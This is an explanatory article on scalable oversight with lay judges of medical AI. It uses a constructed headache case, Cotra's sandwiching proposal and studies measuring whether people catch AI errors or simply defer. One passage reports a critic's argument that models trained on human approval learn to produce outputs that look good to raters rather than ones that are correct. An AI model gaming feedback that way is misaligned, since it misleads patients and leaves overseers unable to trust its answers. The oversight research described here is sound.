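# Can non-experts check an AI's diagnostic reasoning? Scalable oversight with lay judges in medicine

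## What a non-expert has to do to check a diagnosis

Scalable oversight is the set of methods that people or weaker AI models use to supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably evaluate alone. Medicine has been one of its leading examples since 2021, because a language model will write a page of diagnostic reasoning for anyone who asks, and most of the people who ask have no medical training. A lay judge is a person without that training who must decide whether an AI's medical answer or reasoning is right.

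AI systems now diagnose well enough to make a lay judge's job hard. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested an OpenAI reasoning model on material that included 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At triage, the first sorting of patients on arrival, the model gave a correct or near-correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. The reviewers who graded the answers did not know which came from the model. The model's first answer was still wrong for about 25 of the 76 patients. It worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and nonverbal cues a clinician takes in. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, thought the model was unlikely to do as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital,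 according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026).

Microsoft's results are more striking, but its test was less like hospital practice. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of clinical experts. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gave its score as 83%. The study has passed peer review, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) noted that the comparison took place under controlled simulation conditions. By contrast, Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, publicised a 2026 paper on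 language models and clinical reasoning with the message that AI chatbots lack such reasoning.

### From findings to a decision

A doctor starts with what the patient reports, the examination findings and the test results. From these the doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain them. The ranking depends partly on how common each condition is and how well it fits the findings. The doctor also considers how dangerous each condition is, and will often investigate an unlikely one first if missing it could kill the patient.

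New findings change the order of the possible diagnoses. In one of the Boston cases, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was failing. KIOS reported that the model found a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, in the patient's records and correctly proposed lupus as the explanation.

Test results also reorder the list, by an amount that depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A normal result on a sensitive test moves a condition down the list but rarely rules it out. The doctor then has to treat, test again or send the patient home, usually before anyone is certain, because waiting is also risky.

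So someone who wants to check a diagnosis has several separate jobs:

- establish that the findings are true and that nothing important is missing from them;
- notice a condition that should be on the list and isn't;
- work out whether each test result can bear the weight that the argument puts on it;
- ask whether the final decision suits the probability that remains and the harm that would follow from a mistake.

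A judge can do well at some of these and fail completely at another.

### A constructed case: the 14-hour scan

The following patient is invented, though the clinical facts around her are real. A woman arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. She has had migraines before. She is awake and fully orientated, light hurts her eyes, and she has vomited. Fourteen hours after the headache began, she has a CT scan of the head (a cross-sectional X-ray), and it looks normal. An AI system with access to her record argues as follows:

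1. A sudden severe headache can come from migraine as well as from bleeding.
2. The patient has a history of migraine, and vomiting and sensitivity to light are typical of it.
3. She is alert, and her neurological examination is normal.
4. The CT scan shows no blood, which rules out a bleed.
5. The diagnosis is migraine. Treat the pain and send her home.

The alternative is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). The risk of death is high and survivors often have severe disabilities, according to NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. A headache that peaks within one to five minutes is a warning sign, but most people who have one do not have a haemorrhage. NICE lists migraine among the other causes. Vomiting and sensitivity to light appear in step 2 as evidence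 for migraine, but NICE also lists them as signs of a haemorrhage.

The argument fails at step 4. Blood around the brain spreads and breaks down, so it becomes harder to see on a scan as the hours pass. *Subarachnoid haemorrhage in the emergency department (SHED)* (Roberts, Hirst and Birse, 2024) provides the best figures for this, from a study that followed 3,663 alert adults with acute headache at 88 British emergency departments.

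| Hours from onset to CT | Patients with a bleed | Bleeds that CT detected | Sensitivity | Chance of a bleed after a normal CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 101 | 98 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| 6–12 | 55 | 52 | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| 12–18 | 17 | 16 | 94.1% | 0.3% |
| 18–24 | 12 | 9 | 75.0% | 1.5% |
| 24–48 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% | 1.2% |

The last column shows a slightly smaller chance of a bleed after a normal scan at 12–18 hours than after one in the first six, even though sensitivity is lower at 12–18 hours. This is because fewer of the people scanned later had a bleed, 5.3% against 13.1% in the earliest group. The calculation multiplies the odds of a bleed before the test by a likelihood ratio, which for a normal result is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. For the 12–18 hour group, the odds before the test were 17 to 306, or 0.056. Sensitivity was 94.1% and specificity 100%, so the ratio is 0.059. Multiplying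 the two gives odds of about 0.003, which is a chance of roughly 0.3%.

Migraine may well be the right answer, and a bleed is improbable. But the scan's sensitivity was estimated from 17 patients with bleeds, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 75.0% to 99.7%. If the sensitivity is 75.0% and this patient's risk before the scan was that of the earliest group, the same calculation gives about a 3.6% chance of a bleed, or one patient in 28, which is too high to say that the scan rules out a bleed.

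Guidelines address the remaining doubt with a second test. If a radiologist reports a normal scan done within six hours of onset, NICE advises against a routine lumbar puncture, in which a clinician uses a needle to draw fluid from around the spinal cord. If the normal scan was done later, NICE advises clinicians to consider a lumbar puncture, but to wait until at least 12 hours after onset, because the test looks for bilirubin, a product of broken-down blood that takes time to appear. At 14 hours, the patient meets both conditions. American advice is similar. The guideline summary in AAFP's *Management of Patients With Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* recommends a lumbar puncture once six hours have passed. ABEM (2024), the board that certifies American emergency physicians, relays a recommendation for either a lumbar puncture or CT angiography, a scan of the arteries, for patients doctors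 still consider at risk.

A competent doctor might still decide against a lumbar puncture. Roberts and colleagues report that 97% of the lumbar punctures in their study came back negative, and they present their figures to help doctors and patients decide together. But a competent doctor would consider whether to do one, and the AI skips that question in step 4. The decision is also urgent, because the risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours and 14 of those have passed.

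The diagnosis of migraine is probably correct, but one step of the argument for it is false, and the error matters because it removes a test from the plan. This makes the judge's task harder than marking a quiz against an answer key. A judge who looks only at the diagnosis could approve it and be right without having checked any of the reasoning.

### Missing evidence and missing training

A judge could accept step 4 because of an information gap or a knowledge gap. A neurologist who receives only the AI's summary, with the words "CT head normal", has an information gap, meaning that she could follow the reasoning but cannot see evidence that the AI can see. She knows that the hour of the scan matters, but the summary doesn't include it. The patient's brother, who has the entire record open, has a knowledge gap, meaning that he can see the evidence but lacks the training to interpret it.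 He sees that the headache began at six in the morning and that the scan took place at eight in the evening, but he doesn't realize that these times matter.

One line from the record is enough for the neurologist, but the brother can't use it without knowing a rule (after six hours, a normal scan is no longer conclusive) and having some reason to believe it. If the AI supplies the rule, he again has to judge the AI's medical claims. A published guideline would be a better source, but he would have to know that one exists and recognise that it applies here.

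Many real judges have both gaps at once. Sometimes the AI also lacks information. The patient knows whether the pain peaked in one minute or built up over an hour, but her record may contain only "severe headache". NICE tells clinicians to take a careful history on this point, and to ask witnesses if the patient finds it hard to describe. A lay judge who is also the patient can therefore check this finding better than anyone else, but may be unable to check the reasoning two steps later.

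### Sandwiching, and the objection to it

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to test methods of supervising AI when the supervisors cannot tell good output from bad. Researchers would practise on models that already had more knowledge of some subject than some people did. Her leading example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. It didn't reliably do so by default, because it had been trained to continue a piece of text as whoever might have written it would, and that could well be a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people could get the best advice the model was capable of, and how they could recognise it when they had less knowledge than the model.

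Her proposed experiment is called sandwiching because the model sits between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise a model more knowledgeable than they are, and experts, who are kept out of the process, grade the result. For the headache case, the non-experts might be people with no medical training, free to question the AI, look things up or use other AI tools. The experts would be emergency physicians. The method succeeds to the extent that the lay group reaches the same judgements as the physicians.

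A commenter on the post predicted that many readers would miss an essential requirement of the exercise, which is that training must completely exclude the experts and any data they produced. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed it more. The requirement matters because, as another commenter worried, a developer who only wants a model that gives expert medical advice can train it on a collection of such advice. That may well produce a better product, but it doesn't show anyone how to supervise a system in a field where no such collection exists.

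The first commenter also objected to the wider programme, arguing that a model trained on human approval will learn to produce outputs that look good to humans, whether or not they are good. He expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to fail, while producing demonstrations that impressed investors and engineers, who can be misled in the same way. He put 80% on the claim that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that generalises across fields without major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what he wants and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter thought that, even after centuries of practice, such pairs still do worse than an owner who is also a legal expert.

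In the headache case, untrained raters might compare "your scan rules out a bleed" with "your scan makes a bleed unlikely, and you should discuss a lumbar puncture". If they tend to prefer the first, training on their choices will make step 4 more common.

Cotra agreed that this was a major problem but disagreed about how hopeless it was, because she thought so little work had gone into it that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. The objection is strongest against plain human feedback, which sandwiching is meant to improve on. Sandwiching at least exposes the failure, because the experts at the end are harder to fool than the supervisors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft, saw the same advantage but warned that researchers must not try too many times. Each time they use expert grades to adjust the method, they add a little of the experts'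 knowledge to it. Medicine offers some protection because outcomes, such as a lumbar puncture result or the 28 days of follow-up in the British headache study, can supplement expert opinion.

Another suggestion from the comments was to create non-experts by hiding some relevant facts from people who could otherwise do the task. This information gap is easy to set up and control, but the commenter conceded that it leaves out the harder situation, in which supervisors lack the concepts. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and in consultancy, one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Results from either method apply to lay judges in medicine only to the extent that the experiment reproduced the gap those judges have.

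### Who already judges medical AI

Non-experts make these judgements every day, in at least four settings. In the most familiar, a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom and must decide whether to act on the reply. She experiences her symptoms first-hand but knows little about how to interpret them, and no expert grades her decision afterwards.

Paid raters check diagnoses indirectly, by choosing the better of two answers, and developers train the model on their choices. A patient who wrongly approves step 4 endangers herself, but raters who consistently make that mistake can change the answers the model gives to everyone.

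Weaker language models also grade the output of stronger ones, because human grading is slow and expensive. Giving the weaker model the entire record removes the information gap, but how much of the record it understands remains uncertain.

The fourth group is clinicians who review work outside their specialty or above their level of experience. They have far more training than a lay judge but can still rely on an AI when it is wrong, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, graded diagnoses from an AI system called Doctorina and passed uncertain judgements to a senior physician. Under this arrangement, the senior physician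 sees only the judgements that a resident doubts. The residents also had a reference answer for each case, which a doctor looking at the 14-hour scan would not have.

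## How to measure whether a judge is checking or deferring

Suppose an AI system gives the right diagnosis 98% of the time, and a lay judge accepts every answer without reading it. She scores 98% against an answer key, although she has caught none of the AI's mistakes. A second judge reads everything and rejects half of the wrong answers, but also one in 20 of the right ones. She scores about 94%, so the judge who checks has lower overall accuracy than the one who defers.

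Researchers still use accuracy more than any other measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy doesn't show whether people followed the good advice and resisted the bad.

A gain in accuracy can look like successful oversight even when judges would have done better by deferring, which means following the AI's answer whether or not it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The language model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards,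 but they would have scored 75% by adopting its answer every time. They moved about half as far towards the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so they did discriminate a little, but not well enough to beat deference.

Debate and consultancy experiments often have the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to a consultant scores only 50%. This makes deference easy to see, but real systems are wrong much less often.

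### Three rates instead of one score

Three quantities separate checking from deferring:

- p is how often the AI is right;
- a is how often the judge accepts a right answer;
- c is the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the judge rejects.

Right answers that the judge accepts make up a share pa of all answers. Wrong answers that she accepts make up (1 − p)(1 − c). The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

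pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

A judge who cannot tell right from wrong accepts wrong answers exactly as often as right ones, so 1 − c equals a, and the formula reduces to p. Her approval adds nothing to what was already known about the AI. The discrimination index, a + c − 1, is zero for such a judge, whether she accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and it is 1 for a perfect judge. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to rate how well a test detects a disease, just as the discrimination index rates how well a judge detects the AI's errors.

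The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because a judge who rejects everything catches every error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five language models judged restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Together the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors, but the strictest one also rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct recommendations, depending on how much detail came with them. Chen and colleagues use a distinction from signal detection theory between how well a judge tells good work from bad and how much doubt she needs before she rejects it (her threshold). An accuracy score mixes the two. The discrimination index is better, but it also shifts somewhat when only the threshold changes, so studies should report a and c separately as well.

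Researchers also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer. If the experiment scores reasoning, a judge who rejects the argument about the 14-hour scan has caught an error, because one step is false, but if it scores diagnoses, she has probably raised a false alarm. She may also have rejected the argument for a bad reason, such as disliking chatbots. Chen and colleagues checked for this by recording whether a judge named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated, which happened in 98% of catches. A medical study could similarly ask the judge to point to the faulty step.

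Acceptance is similarly ambiguous. If the patient's brother already thought she had a migraine, his agreement with the AI may be neither checking nor deference. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The informative cases are those where the two answers differ, because they show whether a person who started out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong, and whether a person who started out wrong switches when the AI is right.

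### A worked example with nurses

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) provides real values for a and c. The pilot study had 68 participants from a paid online panel, of whom 59 said they were registered nurses and nine said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. GPT-4 drafted the material using a 2010 medical textbook as its reference, and one physician reviewed it. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost ten points.

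Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50%. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, so a is about 0.83 and the discrimination index is about 0.33. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted their 50 missing responses as rejections. Without those responses, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. The index barely changes, at 0.35, but participants appear less overcautious.

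Suppose the same participants reviewed 1,000 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. They would accept 750 of the 900 right answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate among the 800 accepted answers would be 6.25%, down from 10% before review. They would also reject 200 answers, 150 of which were right. The table repeats the calculation for other systems.

| AI is right (p) | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Errors among accepted answers | Right answers rejected per error caught |
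|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.3 |
| 75% | 75.0% | 75% | 16.7% | 1 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 90% | 6.25% | 3 |
| 98% | 82.7% | 98% | 1.2% | 16 |

The judge is equally discerning in every row. She does better than blind acceptance when the AI is poor, the same when the AI is right 75% of the time, and much worse when the AI is good.

These participants were clinicians, most working outside their usual role, so the figures don't describe lay judges. The table also assumes that they would behave the same way with a better AI, which is doubtful because they had learned from feedback that this one was wrong about half the time.

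Asking people how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for counting how often they accept its recommendations. Before they saw any feedback, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

More medical training does not guarantee a high index. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asked ten physicians at a Japanese university hospital whether the true diagnosis appeared in an AI's list of ten possibilities. Each physician judged 20 cases drawn from real patients, with three minutes for each. They said yes for 87 of the 100 lists that contained the diagnosis and no for only 36 of the 100 that didn't, which gives an index of 0.23. The cases were harder than the nurses'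 and the question was different, so the results can't show which group judged better. In both studies, though, the judges were much better at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones.

### When review is worth its false alarms

Whether a judge like the nurses is worth having depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Compared with accepting everything, review prevents the harm of an accepted error in a share (1 − p)c of cases. In a share p(1 − a), it adds the harm of rejecting a right answer. So review pays only if

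(1 − p)c × harm of an accepted error > p(1 − a) × harm of a rejected right answer.

If the AI is right in 98% of cases (p = 0.98), the nurses' rates mean that they reject a wrong answer in 1% of cases and a right answer in about 16%. Review therefore reduces harm overall only if accepting an error does more than about 16 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. At p = 0.9, the threshold is about three times.

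In the headache case, review would easily pass this test. Accepting the error could mean missing a bleed that kills the patient, while a needless rejection might lead to an unnecessary lumbar puncture. British emergency doctors already accept a higher ratio, about 32 negative lumbar punctures for every positive one in the study by Roberts and colleagues. For advice about a mild rash, the ratio of 16 is harder to justify. The harm from a needless rejection also depends on what the patient does next. Rejecting a correct "go to hospital" delays her by an hour if she then calls a doctor, but could do her much more harm if she stays at home.

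The inequality leaves out the time that review takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the minutes spent looking. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if it gets through. Checking saves time only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. The model includes no false alarms, so the threshold would be higher for a judge who wrongly rejects correct answers.

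### Why rare errors are hard to study

The more accurate an AI is, the more cases a study needs to measure how often judges catch its errors. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 errors (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²). If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a study needs about 4,800 cases to collect that many errors, and experts may have to grade every case to find them. Repeated judgements of the same error can't fully replace judgements of different errors, because that error may be unusually obvious. The nurses' 748 decisions about wrong recommendations covered only 22 different cases.

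The usual solution is to insert far more errors than the AI would make, but people seem to catch a smaller share of problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised more false alarms in that session (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. Rarity may not explain the whole gap in missed cancers, because the radiologists read the scans as part of their ordinary work the first time and in an experiment the second.

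Lay people show a similar effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students seemed to miss slightly more than a single student did. Majority votes correct errors only when the typical voter is right more often than wrong, and here the students shared the same bias.

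Both tasks involved looking at images, not judging an AI's argument. But if the effect carries over, an experiment in which 50% of the answers are wrong will overestimate how often judges catch the errors of an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. Lijo found a related effect in a model judge that checked briefs against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

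A hospital could copy the mammogram study and insert known errors into a reviewer's normal work at a low rate. This would measure how often the reviewer catches errors under realistic conditions, though it would be slow. It would also need safeguards so that no planted error reached a patient.

### Confidence and calibration

A judge who can only accept or reject an answer doesn't show how sure she is. If she instead gives the probability that each answer is right, researchers can test her calibration, meaning whether her probabilities match how often the answers are right. When a calibrated judge gives answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better.

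Like accuracy, calibration alone doesn't show whether a judge is checking or deferring. A judge who says "98%" about every answer from a system that is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. To catch errors, she also has to give lower probabilities to the wrong answers than to the right ones.

When judges report probabilities, researchers can set the threshold for rejecting an answer afterwards, based on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong answer is 16 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the judge should reject any answer with more than a 1 in 17 chance of being wrong, or about 6%. This is hard because she has to distinguish a 3% chance of error from a 10% chance, and people's estimates of how accurate AI systems are are often off by much more than that. The physicians in Sakamoto and colleagues' study reported 72.5% confidence in an AI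 whose lists contained the right diagnosis half the time. Looking things up may not fix this. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Researchers can correct some miscalibration after the fact. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues asked people for probabilities and used images with known answers to estimate how far off those probabilities were. Adjusting the crowd's combined estimates accordingly reduced classification errors and miscalibration. This works when a judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident, but it can't help when a judge gives right and wrong answers the same probability.

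### When the experts disagree

All of these rates assume that somebody knows which answers are right. In medicine this reference standard usually comes from doctors, and doctors disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the grades that 186 physicians gave to AI answers in HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing language models. In each of 29,511 cases, at least two physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Many of the criteria called for a judgement about quality, so this doesn't mean that doctors dispute 22.5% of diagnoses. But doctors often disagree about diagnoses too. In a study the paper cites, pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time overall, and 48% of the time for borderline abnormal tissue.

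Even slight disagreement among specialists matters when the AI is rarely wrong. Three specialists who independently classified mouth images for *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* agreed completely on 97.5% of their assessments. The remaining 2.5% is more than the 2% error rate of an AI that is right 98% of the time.

Suppose an AI gives 2,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and the reference standard is wrong in a random 2.5% of cases. The reference will label 49 right answers as wrong, along with 39 of the 40 real errors. A perfect judge will reject those 39 and accept the 49, so her measured catch rate will be 39 out of 88, or 44%, and she would look like a worse judge than the nurses.

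Published studies often hide this uncertainty. Researchers commonly merge several opinions into one label by majority vote, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that two votes out of three then look the same as three out of three. It discusses scoring against the share of votes instead. Other datasets contain no second opinion. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 29 of the 167 datasets used to test AI systems on eye images each had only one labeller.

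Better information can reduce some of the disagreement. In HealthBench, the odds that experts split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. These information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Researchers could also keep only the cases on which every expert agrees, but that would remove many of the borderline ones, where a judge most needs help. Planted errors, like those in the nurses' study, give a firmer answer key because the researchers know what they changed, but a deliberate mistake may be easier or harder to spot than one an AI makes by itself.

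## How well lay people judge an AI's medical answers unaided

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom get one answer, which nobody challenges. Researchers who have tested lay people in this position have reached quite different conclusions about how well they judge the answers. Much of the difference comes from the errors participants had to catch, which ranged from doubtful advice to clearly false claims.

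Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reached the most pessimistic conclusion, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

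They then ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer from a doctor or from the high-accuracy or low-accuracy group of AI answers. In the first experiment, participants judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

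People who can't tell who wrote an answer may still be able to tell that it's bad, so the second experiment is more relevant here. In it, participants judged the answers on their content without knowing who had written them.

| Who wrote the answer | Judged it valid | Trust (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
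| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, their catch rate was 13% and their discrimination index was 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the panel of nurses and physicians. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. So participants treated doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer much alike, and the experiment doesn't show that they preferred bad AI advice to a doctor's.

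One of the paper's examples shows why such answers are hard to fault. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually escapes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to object, and the hedge makes the answer look careful.

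The participants may have been better judges than an index of 0.08 implies. Three maybes and a yes were enough to label an answer "low accuracy", so the label didn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong. The four physicians who graded the answers also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians grade answers without knowing the source, and these physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's lower. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label, and participants would have been right to accept those. The physicians graded accuracy, completeness and strength but not harm, although the paper calls the advice potentially harmful.

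The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors' answers were short forum posts, some hurried and full of typos, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's.

The study used a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to newer models because those models still make things up. That seems plausible for the errors that remain, but newer models make fewer errors and probably different ones, so the 13% is a poor estimate of the share a lay person would catch today.

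### Errors that people do notice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found lay people considerably more sceptical. In August 2025 they surveyed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, about 15 short chatbot conversations. The conversations covered five health problems, with two accurate replies and one inaccurate reply for each. Participants rated how far they agreed that the advice was accurate on a seven-point scale.

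| Inaccurate reply about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |

On average, participants rejected the five inaccurate replies 58% of the time and accepted them 23% of the time. They accepted the accurate replies 75% of the time and rejected them 14% of the time. The discrimination index is 0.44 if a neutral response counts as acceptance and 0.53 if it counts as rejection. Both figures are higher than the nurses' and physicians' index, probably because the errors were easier to spot and not because the participants were better judges.

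Denecke and Gabarron asked a chatbot service to write both accurate and inaccurate replies, and the errors were easier to spot because they were made on request. Some were crude. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and three quarters of participants disagreed. The headache reply blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. Only 41.7% disagreed with it, and more than a third thought it accurate. The headache reply is closer to the mistakes that matter in practice, because it gives an ordinary explanation that is often true.

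In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants rejected false reassurance about heartburn most often, and rejected it no more often for chest pain than for headache. These results fit poorly with the paper's suggestion that people detect false reassurance more easily when a symptom is widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain or a child's fever, than when it is ambiguous, such as heartburn. Differences in how bluntly the replies were worded seem to explain the results better.

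The order of the questions may also have helped. Every participant saw the conversations in the same sequence, and the inaccurate reply was always the second of three about a health problem, straight after an accurate one. Participants could also go back and change their ratings. Shekar and colleagues' participants had no such contrast between accurate and inaccurate replies. An attentive participant might also have noticed the pattern by the fourth or fifth health problem, and the two highest rejection rates were for the last two problems.

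Knowing a chatbot wrote the advice probably matters less. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, and the label had little effect. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but this belief made no clear difference to their trust in low-accuracy ones.

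Denecke and Gabarron also varied the tone of the replies and whether they carried a disclaimer. Tone made little difference. When rating how confident the replies sounded, participants gave all five inaccurate ones between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 7, whether the wording was confident or tentative, and every accurate one at least 4.8. People who doubt advice may also hear it as less confident, so their ratings of how confident an AI sounds may partly measure whether they believe it.

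Disclaimers were no more dependable in prompting participants to seek a second opinion. The share who would seek one ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for replies without one. The disclaimers varied in wording and accompanied different advice, so the survey can't isolate their effect. Another weakness is that Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were inaccurate without asking a clinician.

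### The Oxford trial

In both of these studies, participants read a finished exchange between someone else and an AI, but real patients have to write their own side of the exchange. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested what happens when lay people do this.

The trial had 1,298 adult participants in Britain. Each read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient, for example a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that a good answer might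 mention.

Participants in three of the groups talked to a language model, either GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta or Command R+ from Cohere. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group provided 600 responses.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

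Participants in the trial could fail without ever seeing a good answer, so it doesn't test judgement alone. The researchers searched the conversations and found a relevant condition in 65.7% of those with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The rate fell from 94.9% to roughly 70% during the conversation, then to below 34.5% when participants wrote down their answers.

### When the judge is also the source of the facts

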